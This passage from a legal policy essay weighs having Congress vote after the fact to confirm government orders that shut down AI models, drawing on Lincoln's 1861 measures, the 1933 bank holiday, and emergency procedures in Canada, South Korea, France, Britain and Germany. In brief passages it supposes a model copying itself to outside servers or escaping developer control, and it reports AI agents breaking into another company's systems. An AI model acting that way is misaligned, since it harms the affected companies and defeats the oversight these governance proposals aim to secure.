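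The Senate debated a resolution approving all of this, but it stalled, partly over habeas corpus. On 6 August, Congress passed *An Act to increase the Pay of the Privates*, which set a private's pay at 13 dollars a month. Its third section approved and "legalized" the President's orders since 4 March concerning the army, navy, militia and volunteers, as if Congress had authorized them in advance. On the final vote, a member who objected to that section had to vote against raising soldiers' pay in wartime. The section did not mention habeas corpus, and Congress passed no law on it until March 1863.

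Congress ratified the measures 109 days after Lincoln proclaimed the blockade. The *Public Acts of the Thirty-Seventh Congress* show that it did so on the last day of a session that had lasted just over a month.

By then the Navy had captured several merchant ships. One of them, the *Hiawatha*, had loaded cotton and tobacco in Virginia and sailed a few days after the deadline for neutral ships to leave. In 1863 the U.S. Supreme Court, in the *Prize Cases*, upheld the blockade by five votes to four. The majority held that the President could order it on his own authority because the rebellion was already a war. The majority added that if he had needed approval from Congress, the August law "operated to perfectly cure the defect".

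Justice Samuel Nelson dissented. He argued that no civil war existed in law until Congress recognized one on 13 July, so the earlier captures were void and "no subsequent ratification could make them valid". The owners had been trading lawfully when the Navy took their ships, and he thought Congress could not make that trade unlawful retroactively. He also rejected the argument from urgency, because the President already commanded the armed forces and could assemble Congress "within any thirty days".

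The *Prize Cases* give only limited support to an official who shuts down an AI model. Vladeck's *The Prize Cases and the "Dual Theory" of the Civil War* reads the decision as an endorsement of the President's own war powers, which would not ordinarily cover a private company's computers. The passage on ratification was a fallback. But the Court later relied directly on the 1861 clause in a case summarized by Justia, holding that it validated a May 1861 proclamation that promised recruits a 100-dollar bounty. The government therefore had to pay the bounty to a soldier who had enlisted in July.

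### The bank holiday of 1933

By early March 1933, depositors had been pulling cash out of American banks for a month, and every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals. Franklin Roosevelt took office on Saturday 4 March. At 1 a.m. on Monday he suspended all banking transactions for four days, citing the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, according to Financial History (2023). His authority was doubtful because the 1917 Act was a wartime law and the country was at peace.

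Roosevelt had also called Congress to meet at noon on Thursday 9 March, the last day of the closure. The Congressional Record (1933) shows that the House first called the roll and elected a Speaker. It then approved the Emergency Banking Act by voice vote after less than two hours' consideration, and the Senate passed it 73 to 7. Financial History reports that Roosevelt signed it at about 8:30 that evening, less than four days after he had closed the banks.

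In *An Act To provide relief in the existing national emergency in banking* (1933), the U.S. Congress approved everything the President and the Treasury Secretary had done under the 1917 Act since 4 March. The clause covers orders issued "heretofore or hereafter", so members who wanted to approve one bank closure also approved any future orders the two issued under the 1917 Act. The next section extended that Act to any period of national emergency "declared by the President".

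President Roosevelt (1933) cited the new clause almost at once, in a proclamation that extended the emergency measures beyond 9 March. Presidents kept using the wider power in peacetime until 1977, when Congress confined the 1917 Act to wartime and passed IEEPA for other emergencies. The approval clause was still in the U.S. Code (2011).

The bank holiday worked. Banks began to reopen on 13 March, and by the end of the month the public had returned two-thirds of the cash it had hoarded. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, gives much of the credit to other parts of the Act, which in effect guaranteed deposits by letting the Federal Reserve supply reopened banks with as much currency as they needed. Michigan's governor had closed his state's banks in February without such a guarantee and set off a nationwide rush for cash.

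Congress could follow this part of the example with AI. A law ratifying a shutdown could also set out how the model returns to service, for instance by naming the tests it must pass and who would run them. The law should leave out the word "hereafter".

### What ratification requires, and what it cannot cure

Congress can ratify only what it could have authorized beforehand. It also has to ratify by passing a law, which the President could veto, but this is rarely an obstacle because he will usually want his own officials' action approved.

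Congress must be clear about what it is approving. During the Second World War the government argued that Congress had ratified the detention of loyal Japanese Americans by funding the agency that held them. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944) the Supreme Court disagreed, because a spending law ratifies an action only if it plainly grants "the precise authority which is claimed". An annual budget for the Department of Homeland Security would therefore not ratify a shutdown order, even if members knew about the order when they voted. The 1861 clause was much more explicit, but it approved a whole class of orders without listing them, so the vote was a poor test of whether members supported each one.

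Ratification can defeat lawsuits that have already begun. The government collected duties without authority on American goods entering the Philippines, and importers sued for refunds. Congress ratified the duties while the suits were pending, and in *United States v. Heinszen* (1907) the Supreme Court held that the importers had lost their claims. But in *Forbes Pioneer Boat Line v. Board of Commissioners* (1922), the Court refused to let Florida's legislature wipe out a boat company's claim to canal tolls that the state had collected illegally. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, so a company could not be sure whether it would keep a claim for losses from an unauthorized shutdown that Congress later ratified.

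A later law cannot make past conduct a crime. Even the majority in the *Prize Cases* acknowledged that this objection "might possibly have some weight" in a criminal trial. Suppose an official without the authority to do so orders a company to shut down a model on Monday, the company refuses, and Congress ratifies the order on Friday. Prosecutors could not charge the company for running the model from Monday to Friday. The government might still be able to collect a daily fine for those days, depending on whether a court regarded the fine as punishment.

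Congress also cannot make an unconstitutional act lawful by approving it afterwards. If an official shut down a model because he disliked its political answers, a vote by both chambers would not cure the violation of free speech. If he took a company's property for public use, the government would still owe compensation. Congress cannot reopen a final judgment either, so a company that won its case before the vote would keep what it had won.

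### Two bills on continuing an emergency

When the executive already has temporary authority, the later vote decides how long that authority lasts. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would apply this approach to national emergencies generally. Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025). He and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, reintroduced the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) on 20 August 2026, after an earlier version had cleared a House committee in 2024, according to the Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026).

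Under either bill, a President could declare an emergency and use the powers he named, but both would lapse unless Congress enacted a joint resolution of approval. Each annual renewal would need another such resolution. A President who failed to get approval could not declare the same emergency again during his term.

| | ARTICLE ONE Act | National Emergencies Reform Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time before powers lapse | 30 calendar days | 20 session days in the Senate and 20 legislative days in the House |
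| Ban on declaring the emergency again | For "the same circumstances" | For "substantially the same circumstances" |
| Longest an emergency can last | No limit, with yearly approval | 5 years |
| Changing the list of approved powers on the floor | Members may add or strike powers the President named | No amendments in the Senate |
| If Congress cannot physically meet | The 30 days start when it first convenes | No special rule |
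| Penalties incurred before the powers lapse | They remain due | No special rule |

The word "substantially" makes the ban in Cohen's bill harder to evade. The ARTICLE ONE Act is better on amendments, because members could approve an emergency but strike out one of the powers, which they could not do in the fight over Canadian tariffs. Cohen's bill also allows a resolution to approve only some powers. But it appears to stop the House from taking up the powers until a resolution approving the declaration has become law, so two resolutions might have to go to the President.

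Both bills provide that an approval resolution does not count as a "grant or modification" of the President's authority. A vote to continue an emergency would therefore not ratify an official's order that the emergency statute did not allow, and a company could still challenge that order. An AI statute should include the same clause. Otherwise a vote to keep a shutdown in place could, like the 1933 clause, approve orders that members never examined.

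Both bills exempt emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, the economic emergency law. When *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) described an earlier version of the ARTICLE ONE Act, all but three of the 34 emergencies then in force fell within that exemption. The sponsors of that version wanted the exemption to preserve the President's flexibility over sanctions. It would probably also have covered the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs.

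Neither bill would apply to the powers in the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act as written, because a cabinet secretary could use those powers without the President declaring a national emergency. An AI statute would need to set its own deadline for a confirming vote.

### How long is 20 days?

One bill counts calendar days and the other counts only days when the chambers meet, although their time limits look similar in length. The table assumes that the President declares an emergency on Friday 23 July 2027 and that both chambers, when sitting, meet from Monday to Thursday. In the recess cases, the chambers leave on the day of the declaration, return on Tuesday 7 September, after Labor Day, and do not meet on the October federal holiday.

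| What Congress does | ARTICLE ONE Act | National Emergencies Reform Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sits through August | 30 days, to 22 August | 34 days, to 26 August |
| Takes the recess, and brief sessions count | 30 days, to 22 August | 59 days, to 20 September |
| Takes the recess, and brief sessions do not count | 30 days, to 22 August | 81 days, to 12 October |

In the brief sessions, a chamber opens and closes within minutes and does no business. Both chambers usually hold them every few days during a recess, and the table assumes two a week. Cohen's bill does not specify whether these sessions count, though they probably would. It also does not specify which chamber's date applies when the House reaches its twentieth day before the Senate does. The President could claim to have until the later date, while a company under an order would argue for the earlier one.

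House leaders could also lengthen a deadline counted in legislative days. A legislative day ends only when the House adjourns, so one can last several calendar days if the House recesses overnight instead. A Speaker who supported the President could use this to extend an emergency without a vote.

If the deadline is counted in calendar days, the recess hurts the President instead. His powers end on 22 August even if Congress has not returned, so he has a reason to summon it himself, as Roosevelt did in 1933. The ARTICLE ONE Act has its own recall procedure, but it adds little. The leaders of both chambers would call members back only if they thought the public interest required it and both minority leaders agreed.

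Its exception for a Congress that cannot meet is more dangerous. If an attack kept members away for three months, the President would have emergency powers for three months plus 30 days. The exception makes sense for an invasion, but an AI system that disrupted air travel or communications might also keep members away, and an official could then keep a shutdown in place indefinitely. A fixed maximum duration would prevent this.

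Even 30 calendar days is far too long for most AI orders. The ARTICLE ONE Act gives a House committee ten days, and members must then wait until the third legislative day to force a vote. If a member introduced a resolution on Monday 26 July and the committee resisted, the House could first vote on 11 August, 19 days after the declaration. A suspension as long as that of Anthropic's Fable 5 would have ended the day before.

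Aftergood reports that the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most emergencies under the 2019 version, though they might be fewer or shorter. This is plausible because a President would have less reason to declare an emergency he expected Congress to reject, so the vote could have an effect even if Congress approved most declarations.

### The case for voting later

Members who vote before a shutdown are judging a forecast, while those who vote a week later know what the official did, whether the company obeyed, and which hospitals or businesses had trouble without the model. They may also know more about the original danger, as members of Congress did once OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face break-in.

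A later vote gives members better evidence only if they have time to examine it. When Congress voted in 1933, the bank closure had been in force for more than three days, but many members had no chance to read the bill first, according to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. They knew that the banks were shut and that the President wanted a vote that day. A statute could require the official to publish the evidence within 48 hours and bar a vote until members have had a day or two to read it.

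The other main argument for a vote afterwards is accountability. When officials rely on a statute passed years earlier, they can say Congress authorized the shutdown, while members can say they never approved this one. A vote on the actual order makes both excuses harder to use. Lincoln had to set out what he had done, including the measures he was unsure about, and ask Congress for approval, which it could have refused.

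The House passed the banking bill without recording how anyone voted, and the Congress of 1861 put its approval in a law about soldiers' pay. A later vote can hold members accountable only if it is a recorded vote on a separate measure that names the orders it approves.

### When refusing is too costly

An official who acts first may leave Congress little choice by the time it votes. In July 1861 the armies were already in the field, and voting down Lincoln's measures might have disbanded regiments in the middle of a war. On 9 March 1933 a vote against the banking bill would have let the closure end that night with no plan for reopening. The votes in both years are therefore weak evidence that members agreed with what the President had done, though they may well have agreed.

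An AI shutdown could create the same pressure. Members who vote to end the shutdown take responsibility for switching on a model that an official has called dangerous, and they will be blamed if it then causes harm. Hardly anyone will blame them for leaving a harmless model off for another month, so they have a reason to side with the official even when his evidence is poor.

A drafter can reduce the pressure by giving members options between a full shutdown and a full restart, such as letting the model run more slowly, without internet access or for existing customers only. The ARTICLE ONE Act's rule on striking powers similarly lets members reject the most drastic measure without declaring that there was never an emergency.

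Support for the executive also tends to rise in a crisis, an effect the political scientist John Mueller called "rally round the flag" in 1970. George W. Bush's approval in Gallup polls rose from 51 percent just before the September 11 attacks to 90 percent within two weeks. A vote in the first week after an AI catastrophe might be as lopsided as the votes to authorize force that September, and would then be little evidence of whether the order was justified.

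The close votes on the war with Iran showed that the rally is not automatic. A President may now gain support mainly within his own party, and there may be no rally at all if many people doubt that the danger exists. But when a rally occurs, it is strongest in the days when a company most needs an independent check. Postponing the vote until people were calmer would leave the company shut down for longer, so it is better to vote early and again a few weeks later. The law professor Bruce Ackerman would require a larger majority each time.

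### Pausing, deleting and seizing

The strongest objection to voting afterwards is that some actions cannot be undone. How much this matters depends on what the official has ordered.

| Action | What a vote against it can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a model | The model, usually within hours | Lost customers, and the work people could not do meanwhile |
| Deleting every copy of its weights | Nothing, unless the developer trains a new model | The original model, and much of the evidence about it |
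| Seizing the company | Ownership and legal control | Staff who left, and secrets the government has learned |

A pause is well suited to a later vote because it can be reversed. The company loses money, perhaps a great deal, but it keeps the weights and its engineers can switch the model back on. Congress can also compensate the company for financial losses if it chooses. The remaining damage grows each day, which is a reason to set a short deadline for the vote rather than to require the vote first.

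Deletion is different because Congress has no decision left to make once the last copy is gone. The company could train a replacement at great expense, but the new model would not be identical. Investigators would also lose the best evidence of whether the official had been right, so a company that had hidden something might even welcome the order.

Officials will seldom need to go that far. If a model has copied itself to outside servers, deleting those copies may be urgent, but the government can keep one copy offline in the custody of a court or another independent body. The deletions are then reversible, because the model can be restored from the stored copy. The remaining danger is that someone steals that copy or puts it back into use, which is unlikely to become urgent before Congress can vote. So a statute can let an official delete stray copies at once but require a joint resolution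 before he destroys the last one.

Seizing a company is harder to reverse than it looks. On 8 April 1952 Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He reported the seizure to Congress the next day and wrote again 12 days later, leaving members free to choose another course. Congress neither approved the seizure nor ended it. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman and the government gave the mills back.

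The owners of the steel companies got back much the same mills because their own managers had kept running them. An AI company would be harder to return, because its value lies largely in its researchers, who can resign, and in model weights and methods that officials could copy or study while in charge. The government would also control the company's models and might use them for its own purposes. All of this could begin on the first day, and a vote a week later would not reverse it, so Congress should have to approve a seizure in advance.

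Congress's silence in 1952 also shows the risk of asking for a vote without setting a deadline. Truman acted, reported promptly and invited Congress to decide, which is roughly what supporters of after-the-fact votes recommend. But no rule ended the seizure if members did nothing, so the mill owners had to rely on the courts.

### Gross's case for breaking the law openly

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross argues that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes have to act illegally, but that they must do so openly, admitting what they did and explaining why. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to forgive them. A legislature might ratify the act or protect the officials from lawsuits, a prosecutor might bring no charges, or a jury might acquit. If the public is not persuaded, the officials may face trial, pay damages or lose their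 jobs.

Gross wants to protect ordinary law from emergencies. If a legislature or court stretches a rule to make an emergency measure lawful, the stretched rule can later be used for less serious problems. The 1933 Act fits his concern, since Congress dealt with one bank panic by giving Presidents a peacetime power that lasted 44 years. Leaving the measure illegal keeps the original rule intact. It also puts officials at personal risk, so they should act only when they believe the danger justifies it.

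An early American case comes close to what he has in mind. In 1799 a Navy captain, George Little, seized a Danish ship on instructions from the President that went beyond what the statute allowed. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court held Little personally liable for damages, although he had followed orders. Congress later passed a law to reimburse him. The Court thus enforced the statute and gave the ship's owner a remedy, while Congress spared an officer who had acted in good faith from paying for it himself.

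Presidents have rarely admitted to breaking the law. Lincoln came closest when he said that his troop increases might not be legal, but he defended the suspension of habeas corpus as lawful. Roosevelt cited the 1917 Act, and Truman claimed constitutional authority for the steel seizure. Admitting to breaking the law gives an official's opponents their best evidence, so officials usually look for a lawyer who can supply a legal argument instead.

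The penalties have also weakened since Captain Little's time. In 1982 the Supreme Court gave Presidents complete immunity from damages for their official acts, and in 2024 it gave them broad immunity from prosecution. Other officials have more limited protection from lawsuits, but a President can pardon them for federal crimes. When officials face no serious prospect of punishment, asking for forgiveness is mostly a political exercise. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus also objects that officials who can expect forgiveness are not really bound by law, and that public opinion is a poor safeguard for the people they harm.

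Acting first is harder with AI because shutting down a model safely usually takes the company's own engineers, whereas Lincoln's navy could enforce its blockade without shipowners' cooperation. If an official announced that his order was illegal, the company could refuse, and a judge would probably support it within a day or two. A company willing to obey such an order could have turned the model off voluntarily. The official might still send agents to cut the power at a data centre, but that would be a crude and possibly dangerous way to stop a widely used system.

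Gross's approach makes more sense as a backup to a statute than as a replacement for one. Suppose Congress has written a narrow trigger that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a model poses a danger that the statute doesn't list. The official could pretend that the danger fits the definition. Or he could admit that it doesn't, ask the company to stop voluntarily, and ask Congress to ratify anything he does without the company's agreement. The second course exposes him to more personal risk, and he might lose the vote. But if Congress or a court accepted a false reading of the trigger, every later official with a weaker case could use it too.

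## How other legislatures confirm emergencies

Congress can confirm an emergency only with the approval of both chambers and usually the President's signature. Elsewhere, a single chamber can end martial law overnight, or a committee of 48 can act in place of the whole parliament. These procedures show how other democracies have dealt with the speed problem, although nobody designed them for AI.

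| Country and power | Who declares | How long without a vote | Who votes | If nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: public order emergency | Cabinet | 30 days | Each chamber, and a "no" from either ends it | It runs to day 30 |
| South Korea: martial law | President | No limit | The only chamber, which can end it by a majority of all members | It continues |
| France: state of emergency | President and ministers | 12 days | Both chambers, by passing a law | It ends |
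| United Kingdom: emergency regulations | The Crown on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short | 7 days after ministers present them to Parliament | Both chambers | They end |
| Germany: state of defence | Parliament, at the government's request | None, because the vote comes first | Both chambers, or a Joint Committee if parliament cannot meet | No state of defence, unless an armed attack makes a decision impossible |

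### Canada in February 2022

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) lets the cabinet declare a public order emergency if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to national security has created a crisis no other law can deal with. The declaration takes effect the same day. Ministers then have seven sitting days to present both chambers with a motion to confirm it and their reasons, and each chamber must start debating the motion on its next sitting day. If Parliament is in recess, it must return within seven days and receive the motion on the first day back. Seven sitting days usually take nine calendar days or more, so Parliament may get the motion sooner when it is in recess than when it is in session.

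No government had used Canada's Emergencies Act before 2022. In late January that year, truckers and others protesting against COVID-19 rules occupied the centre of Ottawa, and protesters soon blocked several border crossings. Justin Trudeau's cabinet declared an emergency on 14 February. The next day it restricted public assemblies, allowed officials to requisition tow trucks, and required banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part.

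The Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *Review of the Exercise of Powers and the Performance of Duties* gives the dates of what followed. The government presented its motion to the House of Commons on 16 February. Members debated it from 17 to 21 February, losing a day while police cleared the streets around Parliament, and passed it by 185 votes to 151. By then the Ottawa protest had been over for a day and banks had frozen some 200 accounts. The Senate started its debate on 22 February. The government revoked the emergency on 23 February, after nine days, while senators were still debating, and the Senate dropped the motion without voting.

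Routine Proceedings' *Roundup emergency orders lifted before the Senate votes were cast* (2022) blamed the Senate's schedule, arguing that the Senate should have come back at once and debated the motion alongside the House. The statute is also at fault, because it sets a deadline for starting a confirmation debate but not for ending it, although it limits debate on a motion to revoke an emergency to ten hours. An AI statute should set that kind of limit for both kinds of motion.

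Some other parts of Canada's *Emergencies Act* are worth copying. Ten senators or 20 members of the House can force a vote on revoking an emergency, and their chamber must take up the motion within three sitting days. The Conservatives filed such a motion right after they lost the vote on 21 February, but the emergency ended before the House voted on it. The same number of members can force a vote on a single order, although both chambers must agree to cancel it. A Canadian member can therefore accept that there is an emergency and still vote against one of the measures, which members of Congress could not do in the dispute over fentanyl and tariffs.

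Under the Act, orders too sensitive to publish go to a committee of both chambers, whose members swear an oath of secrecy and can cancel an order by their own vote within 30 days. In 2022 Parliament created the committee on 3 March, eight days after the emergency had ended, when no orders remained to cancel. The committee has since recommended that Parliament appoint its successor within 48 hours of any future declaration. Even 48 hours would be slow in an emergency that lasts only hours, and a permanent committee would avoid the delay.

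### A judge, two courts and the same nine days

The Act requires an inquiry after every emergency. Justice Paul Rouleau led this one, the Public Order Emergency Commission, and concluded in February 2023 that the cabinet had met the "very high threshold" for using the Act. He did not find the facts overwhelming and thought that reasonable, informed people could disagree with him, according to CPAC's *The Commission's Report* (2023).

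The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld its ruling in *2026 FCA 6* (2026). The judges held that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed as the Act defines it, or that existing laws could not resolve the situation. They also held that the assembly rules infringed freedom of expression and that the financial order led to unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*. Written arguments are due as late as May 2027, so the final ruling will come more than five years after the emergency.

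Parliament had written the trigger narrowly to prevent abuse, yet experienced judges with months to study the evidence still disagreed about whether the cabinet had met it. Careful wording in an AI statute won't remove that kind of disagreement, and members who vote within a week will be partly guessing. It helps that the House's vote did not prevent the courts from ruling against the government, so people whose accounts the banks had frozen still had a second check, though a very slow one.

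### A night in Seoul

Under South Korea's constitution, the President must notify the National Assembly of martial law without delay and must lift it if a majority of all members ask him to (Library of Congress, 2024). The Assembly had 300 members, so a request took 151 votes. The request needs no approval from a second chamber, and the President cannot veto it.

Most of the times below come from the Associated Press account in Newsday (2024). The 10:40 p.m. entry is from Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, and the report of soldiers entering the building is from The Korea Times (2024).

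| Time, 3–4 December 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:25 p.m. | President Yoon Suk Yeol declares martial law on television |
| 10:40 p.m. | The main opposition party calls an emergency session, and the leader of Yoon's own party joins the call to annul martial law |
| 11:00 p.m. | Martial law takes effect, and crowds gather outside the Assembly |
| 11:28 p.m. | The military announces that it is suspending political activity |
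| About midnight | More than 150 members have arrived, but many struggle to reach the chamber |
| 12:24 a.m. | Soldiers smash a window and enter the main building, where staff have piled furniture in the corridors |
| 12:35 a.m. | The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, who is 67 and climbed a fence to get in, opens the session |
| 1:02 a.m. | Members vote 190 to 0 to lift martial law, and soldiers begin to leave |
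| About 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet lifts martial law after Yoon accepts the vote |

Members voted a little over two and a half hours after the declaration, and Yoon then took longer than that to comply.

South Korea's vote is good evidence that a legislature can refuse emergency powers overnight, but several things made it easier than a vote on AI would be. Opposition parties held 192 seats. Enough members were near the building to get there within two hours, whereas members of Congress may be a long flight away. The Korean members also didn't need to study any evidence, because Yoon had announced the emergency himself and anyone could see that North Korea had not attacked. Deciding at one in the morning whether a model was about to escape its developer's control would be much harder.

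The vote's effect also depended on people outside the chamber. Won (2025), in *Testing Democratic Resilience*, recalls that a South Korean president ignored a similar vote in 1952. In 2024, she writes, soldiers and police carried out Yoon's orders half-heartedly, and some actively resisted. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, in April 2025, by eight votes to none, according to ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court upholds impeachment of President Yoon*. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence in the first of several criminal cases against him to reach it (ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)).

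South Korea has since tried to make the procedure less dependent on luck. A law of July 2025 bars soldiers and police from the Assembly unless the Speaker lets them in (International IDEA, 2025, *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach*). Six parties then proposed a constitutional amendment that would void martial law at once if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours (Kim and Shim, 2026, *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*). Yoon's former party boycotted the vote in May 2026, and only 178 members attended, short of the 191 votes the amendment needed (Son, 2026, *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*). The new Speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, wants the Assembly to prepare another attempt in 2027 (Ryu and Choi, 2026, *Korea's national assembly speaker proposes constitutional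 amendment on martial law*).

In 2024, soldiers could have kept martial law in force by stopping another 40 members from voting, but under the amendment's 48-hour rule, martial law would end if they kept every member out. If an AI emergency disrupted travel, a similar rule would give the official responding to it a strong reason to help members meet.

### Twelve days in France, seven in Britain

Under a 1955 law, the French government can declare a state of emergency by decree, but only Parliament can extend it beyond 12 days. After gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, the lower house voted 551 to 6 for an extension on 19 November, and the Senate voted 336 to 0 the next day. Police had already searched hundreds of homes without a judge's warrant.

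Twelve days was long enough for both chambers of the French Parliament to pass a full statute, but the limit did little to keep the emergency short. Parliament extended it five more times, until 1 November 2017, and then made some of the powers permanent in an ordinary anti-terrorism law. The first extension also widened the emergency powers, much as Congress did for Roosevelt in 1933. A fixed text for the confirming vote would prevent legislators from adding powers when they confirm an emergency.

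France's limit worked better in May 2024, after riots in New Caledonia, its Pacific territory. President Macron let the state of emergency lapse on the twelfth day instead of asking Parliament for more time. But the prime minister had also blocked TikTok across the territory, using a doctrine judges had developed for "exceptional circumstances" instead of the 1955 law. The block lasted about two weeks, and Parliament never voted on it. In April 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled it unlawful because the government had imposed a total block with no end date and had not tried milder measures first.

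Of the cases here, the TikTok block most resembles an order to shut down an AI model, and the 12-day limit did not apply to it. An AI statute could have the same problem if its time limit does not cover older powers.

Britain sets a shorter limit in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both chambers approve them. Parliament can also amend the regulations. Even if approved, they end after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. If Parliament is due to be away for more than five days, it must return within five. One weakness is that the seven days start when ministers present the regulations, which they must do only "as soon as is reasonably practicable". An AI statute can avoid this by counting from the date the order is made.

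No government has ever used these powers. For the first COVID-19 lockdown in England, ministers used a 1984 public health law, which gave Parliament 28 days, not counting long recesses, to approve the rules. They made the rules on 26 March 2020. The House of Commons approved them on 4 May, 39 days later, and the House of Lords on 12 May. The government could defend this choice because the 2004 Act is meant for cases that existing laws cannot cover. But the Act's strict procedure is of little use if ministers can do the same job under an easier one.

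### Germany's emergency parliament

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, normally requires parliament to vote before the government gains emergency powers. Only parliament can declare a state of defence, which gives the federal government wide powers when an armed attack has begun or is imminent. The declaration needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, the elected chamber, including a majority of all its members, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

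If the situation demands immediate action and Germany's Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, a Joint Committee decides in its place, also by a two-thirds vote, whether a state of defence exists. The committee has 32 members from the Bundestag, in proportion to party strength, and one from each of the 16 states. The state governments cannot instruct their members how to vote. During a state of defence, the committee can also pass laws in place of both chambers, but it cannot amend the Basic Law. The full parliament can repeal anything the committee enacts.

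Parties choose the members of Germany's committee in advance, and the government has to brief them on its defence plans in peacetime, so they would begin with some knowledge of the subject, which the Canadian committee of 2022 did not have. Germany has never needed the committee, so nobody knows whether its 48 members could meet during an attack that prevented the full parliament of more than 600 from meeting. Each absent or mistaken member also matters more in a small committee. With everyone present, 17 votes could block a declaration.

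The second exception requires no vote. If armed forces are attacking German territory and the authorities cannot decide at once, the Basic Law treats the state of defence as declared from the moment the attack began. Lawyers call this a deemed finding. The Federal President announces when the attack began once circumstances allow.

The drafters who added these rules in 1968 were cautious partly because of German history. Under the constitution of the Weimar Republic, the president could issue emergency decrees, and the Reichstag, then the elected chamber, could cancel them by a simple majority. In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled one. President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and reissued the decree in a new form about a week later. The 1968 rules forbid dissolving the Bundestag during a state of defence.

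A deemed finding suits an invasion because an invasion is obvious to everyone. It would have worked badly in July 2026. If a statute had treated an AI emergency as declared once a model broke into another company's systems, OpenAI would have had to stop its agents on 11 July, nine days before it knew they were responsible. A fair version would start the company's duty when it learned of the event, or when it should have learned. That would bring back some of the factual dispute that a deemed finding is meant to avoid.

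Even so, only a deemed finding has the advantage of working without a willing executive. A President who thinks AI danger is a hoax could decline to make a finding, but a company would still have to suspend a model once the statute's conditions were met.

### When governments win too easily

In a parliamentary system, the cabinet holds office because most members of the elected chamber support it. If those members vote down the cabinet's emergency declaration, they embarrass their own leaders, and they may bring down the government and put their own seats at risk. A confirmation vote is therefore a weaker test there than in a legislature the executive doesn't control.

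Trudeau compared Canada's vote on the Emergencies Act motion to a vote on the government's whole programme, which a government must win to stay in office, but he never formally said it was a confidence vote. CTV News' *House of Commons passes Emergencies Act motion after fractious debate* describes two Liberal members who had doubts. Nathaniel Erskine-Smith said he might have opposed keeping the powers now that the blockades were over, but he voted yes because he did not want to help cause an election. Joel Lightbound said he would be inclined to vote no if the government's survival was not at stake. He asked ministers whether it was, got no clear answer and voted yes.

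Two votes would not have changed the result, because the government won by 34. The Liberals lacked a majority, so they depended on the New Democrats, a smaller left-wing party whose leader, Jagmeet Singh, also regarded the vote as one on the government's survival. He called his party's support reluctant and promised to withdraw it once the measures were no longer necessary. No one can know how many members would have voted differently in a free vote. The House approved the declaration after a debate in which members could not see the legal advice behind it, and two courts later held the declaration unlawful.

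A government can lose a vote even when it has a majority. In August 2013 the House of Commons in London refused, by 285 votes to 272, to support military action in Syria, and David Cameron's coalition government gave up the plan. But Cameron had asked before acting. Rejecting an action afterwards is harder, because members have to disown something their government has already done. Members can also win concessions by threatening to rebel. In September 2020, members of Boris Johnson's own party did this over COVID-19 rules, and ministers promised to hold votes before major national measures took effect "wherever possible".

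In the United States, by contrast, members of Congress keep their seats when the President loses a vote, so no one can threaten them with an early election. Party loyalty still matters, as the fights over tariffs showed. A President whose party controls both chambers might win confirmation almost as easily as a prime minister, while one who faces a Congress controlled by the other party might lose a vote on a real emergency. South Korea's President Yoon, for example, could have won approval for very little from the opposition-controlled Assembly in 2024.

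South Africa requires a larger majority for repeated extensions of a state of emergency, which makes it harder for a governing party to prolong one alone. An emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension takes a majority, and each later one takes 60 percent of the members. A party with 60 percent of the seats could still extend an emergency without other parties' votes.

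### What Congress could copy

| Device | Where it exists | Could Congress use it? |
|---|---|---|
| One chamber cancels an emergency | Canada, South Korea | No |
| A committee votes for the whole legislature | Germany | No |
| A committee cancels secret orders | Canada | No, but it can read them |
| Powers end unless the legislature approves | France, United Kingdom | Yes, if approval takes a joint resolution |
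| A few members can force a vote | Canada | Yes, but either chamber can suspend the rule |
| The legislature must return from recess | Canada, United Kingdom | Partly |
| A larger majority for later extensions | South Africa | Only as a rule of each chamber |
| A deemed finding | Germany | Yes, if the statute defines the event clearly |
| A compulsory inquiry | Canada | Yes |

*Chadha* rules out the first three devices in the United States. Allowing them would take a constitutional amendment, which needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and ratification by 38 states. South Korea's amendment failed because too few members attended the vote, even though soldiers had broken into the National Assembly less than two years earlier.

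Congress can still copy what these committees do before a vote. An American committee could receive secret orders within two days, as Canada's is supposed to, or sooner if the statute required it. It could also get regular briefings outside emergencies, as Germany's does. It could tell other members whether the evidence supported an order, though it could not cancel one.

A recall rule is harder to enforce. A statute probably could not force the President to convene Congress. Congress could require its own leaders to call members back within two days, but either chamber could set that requirement aside. The rule requiring larger majorities has the same weakness, because a joint resolution that passes by a simple majority and gets the President's signature becomes law even if an earlier statute required more votes.

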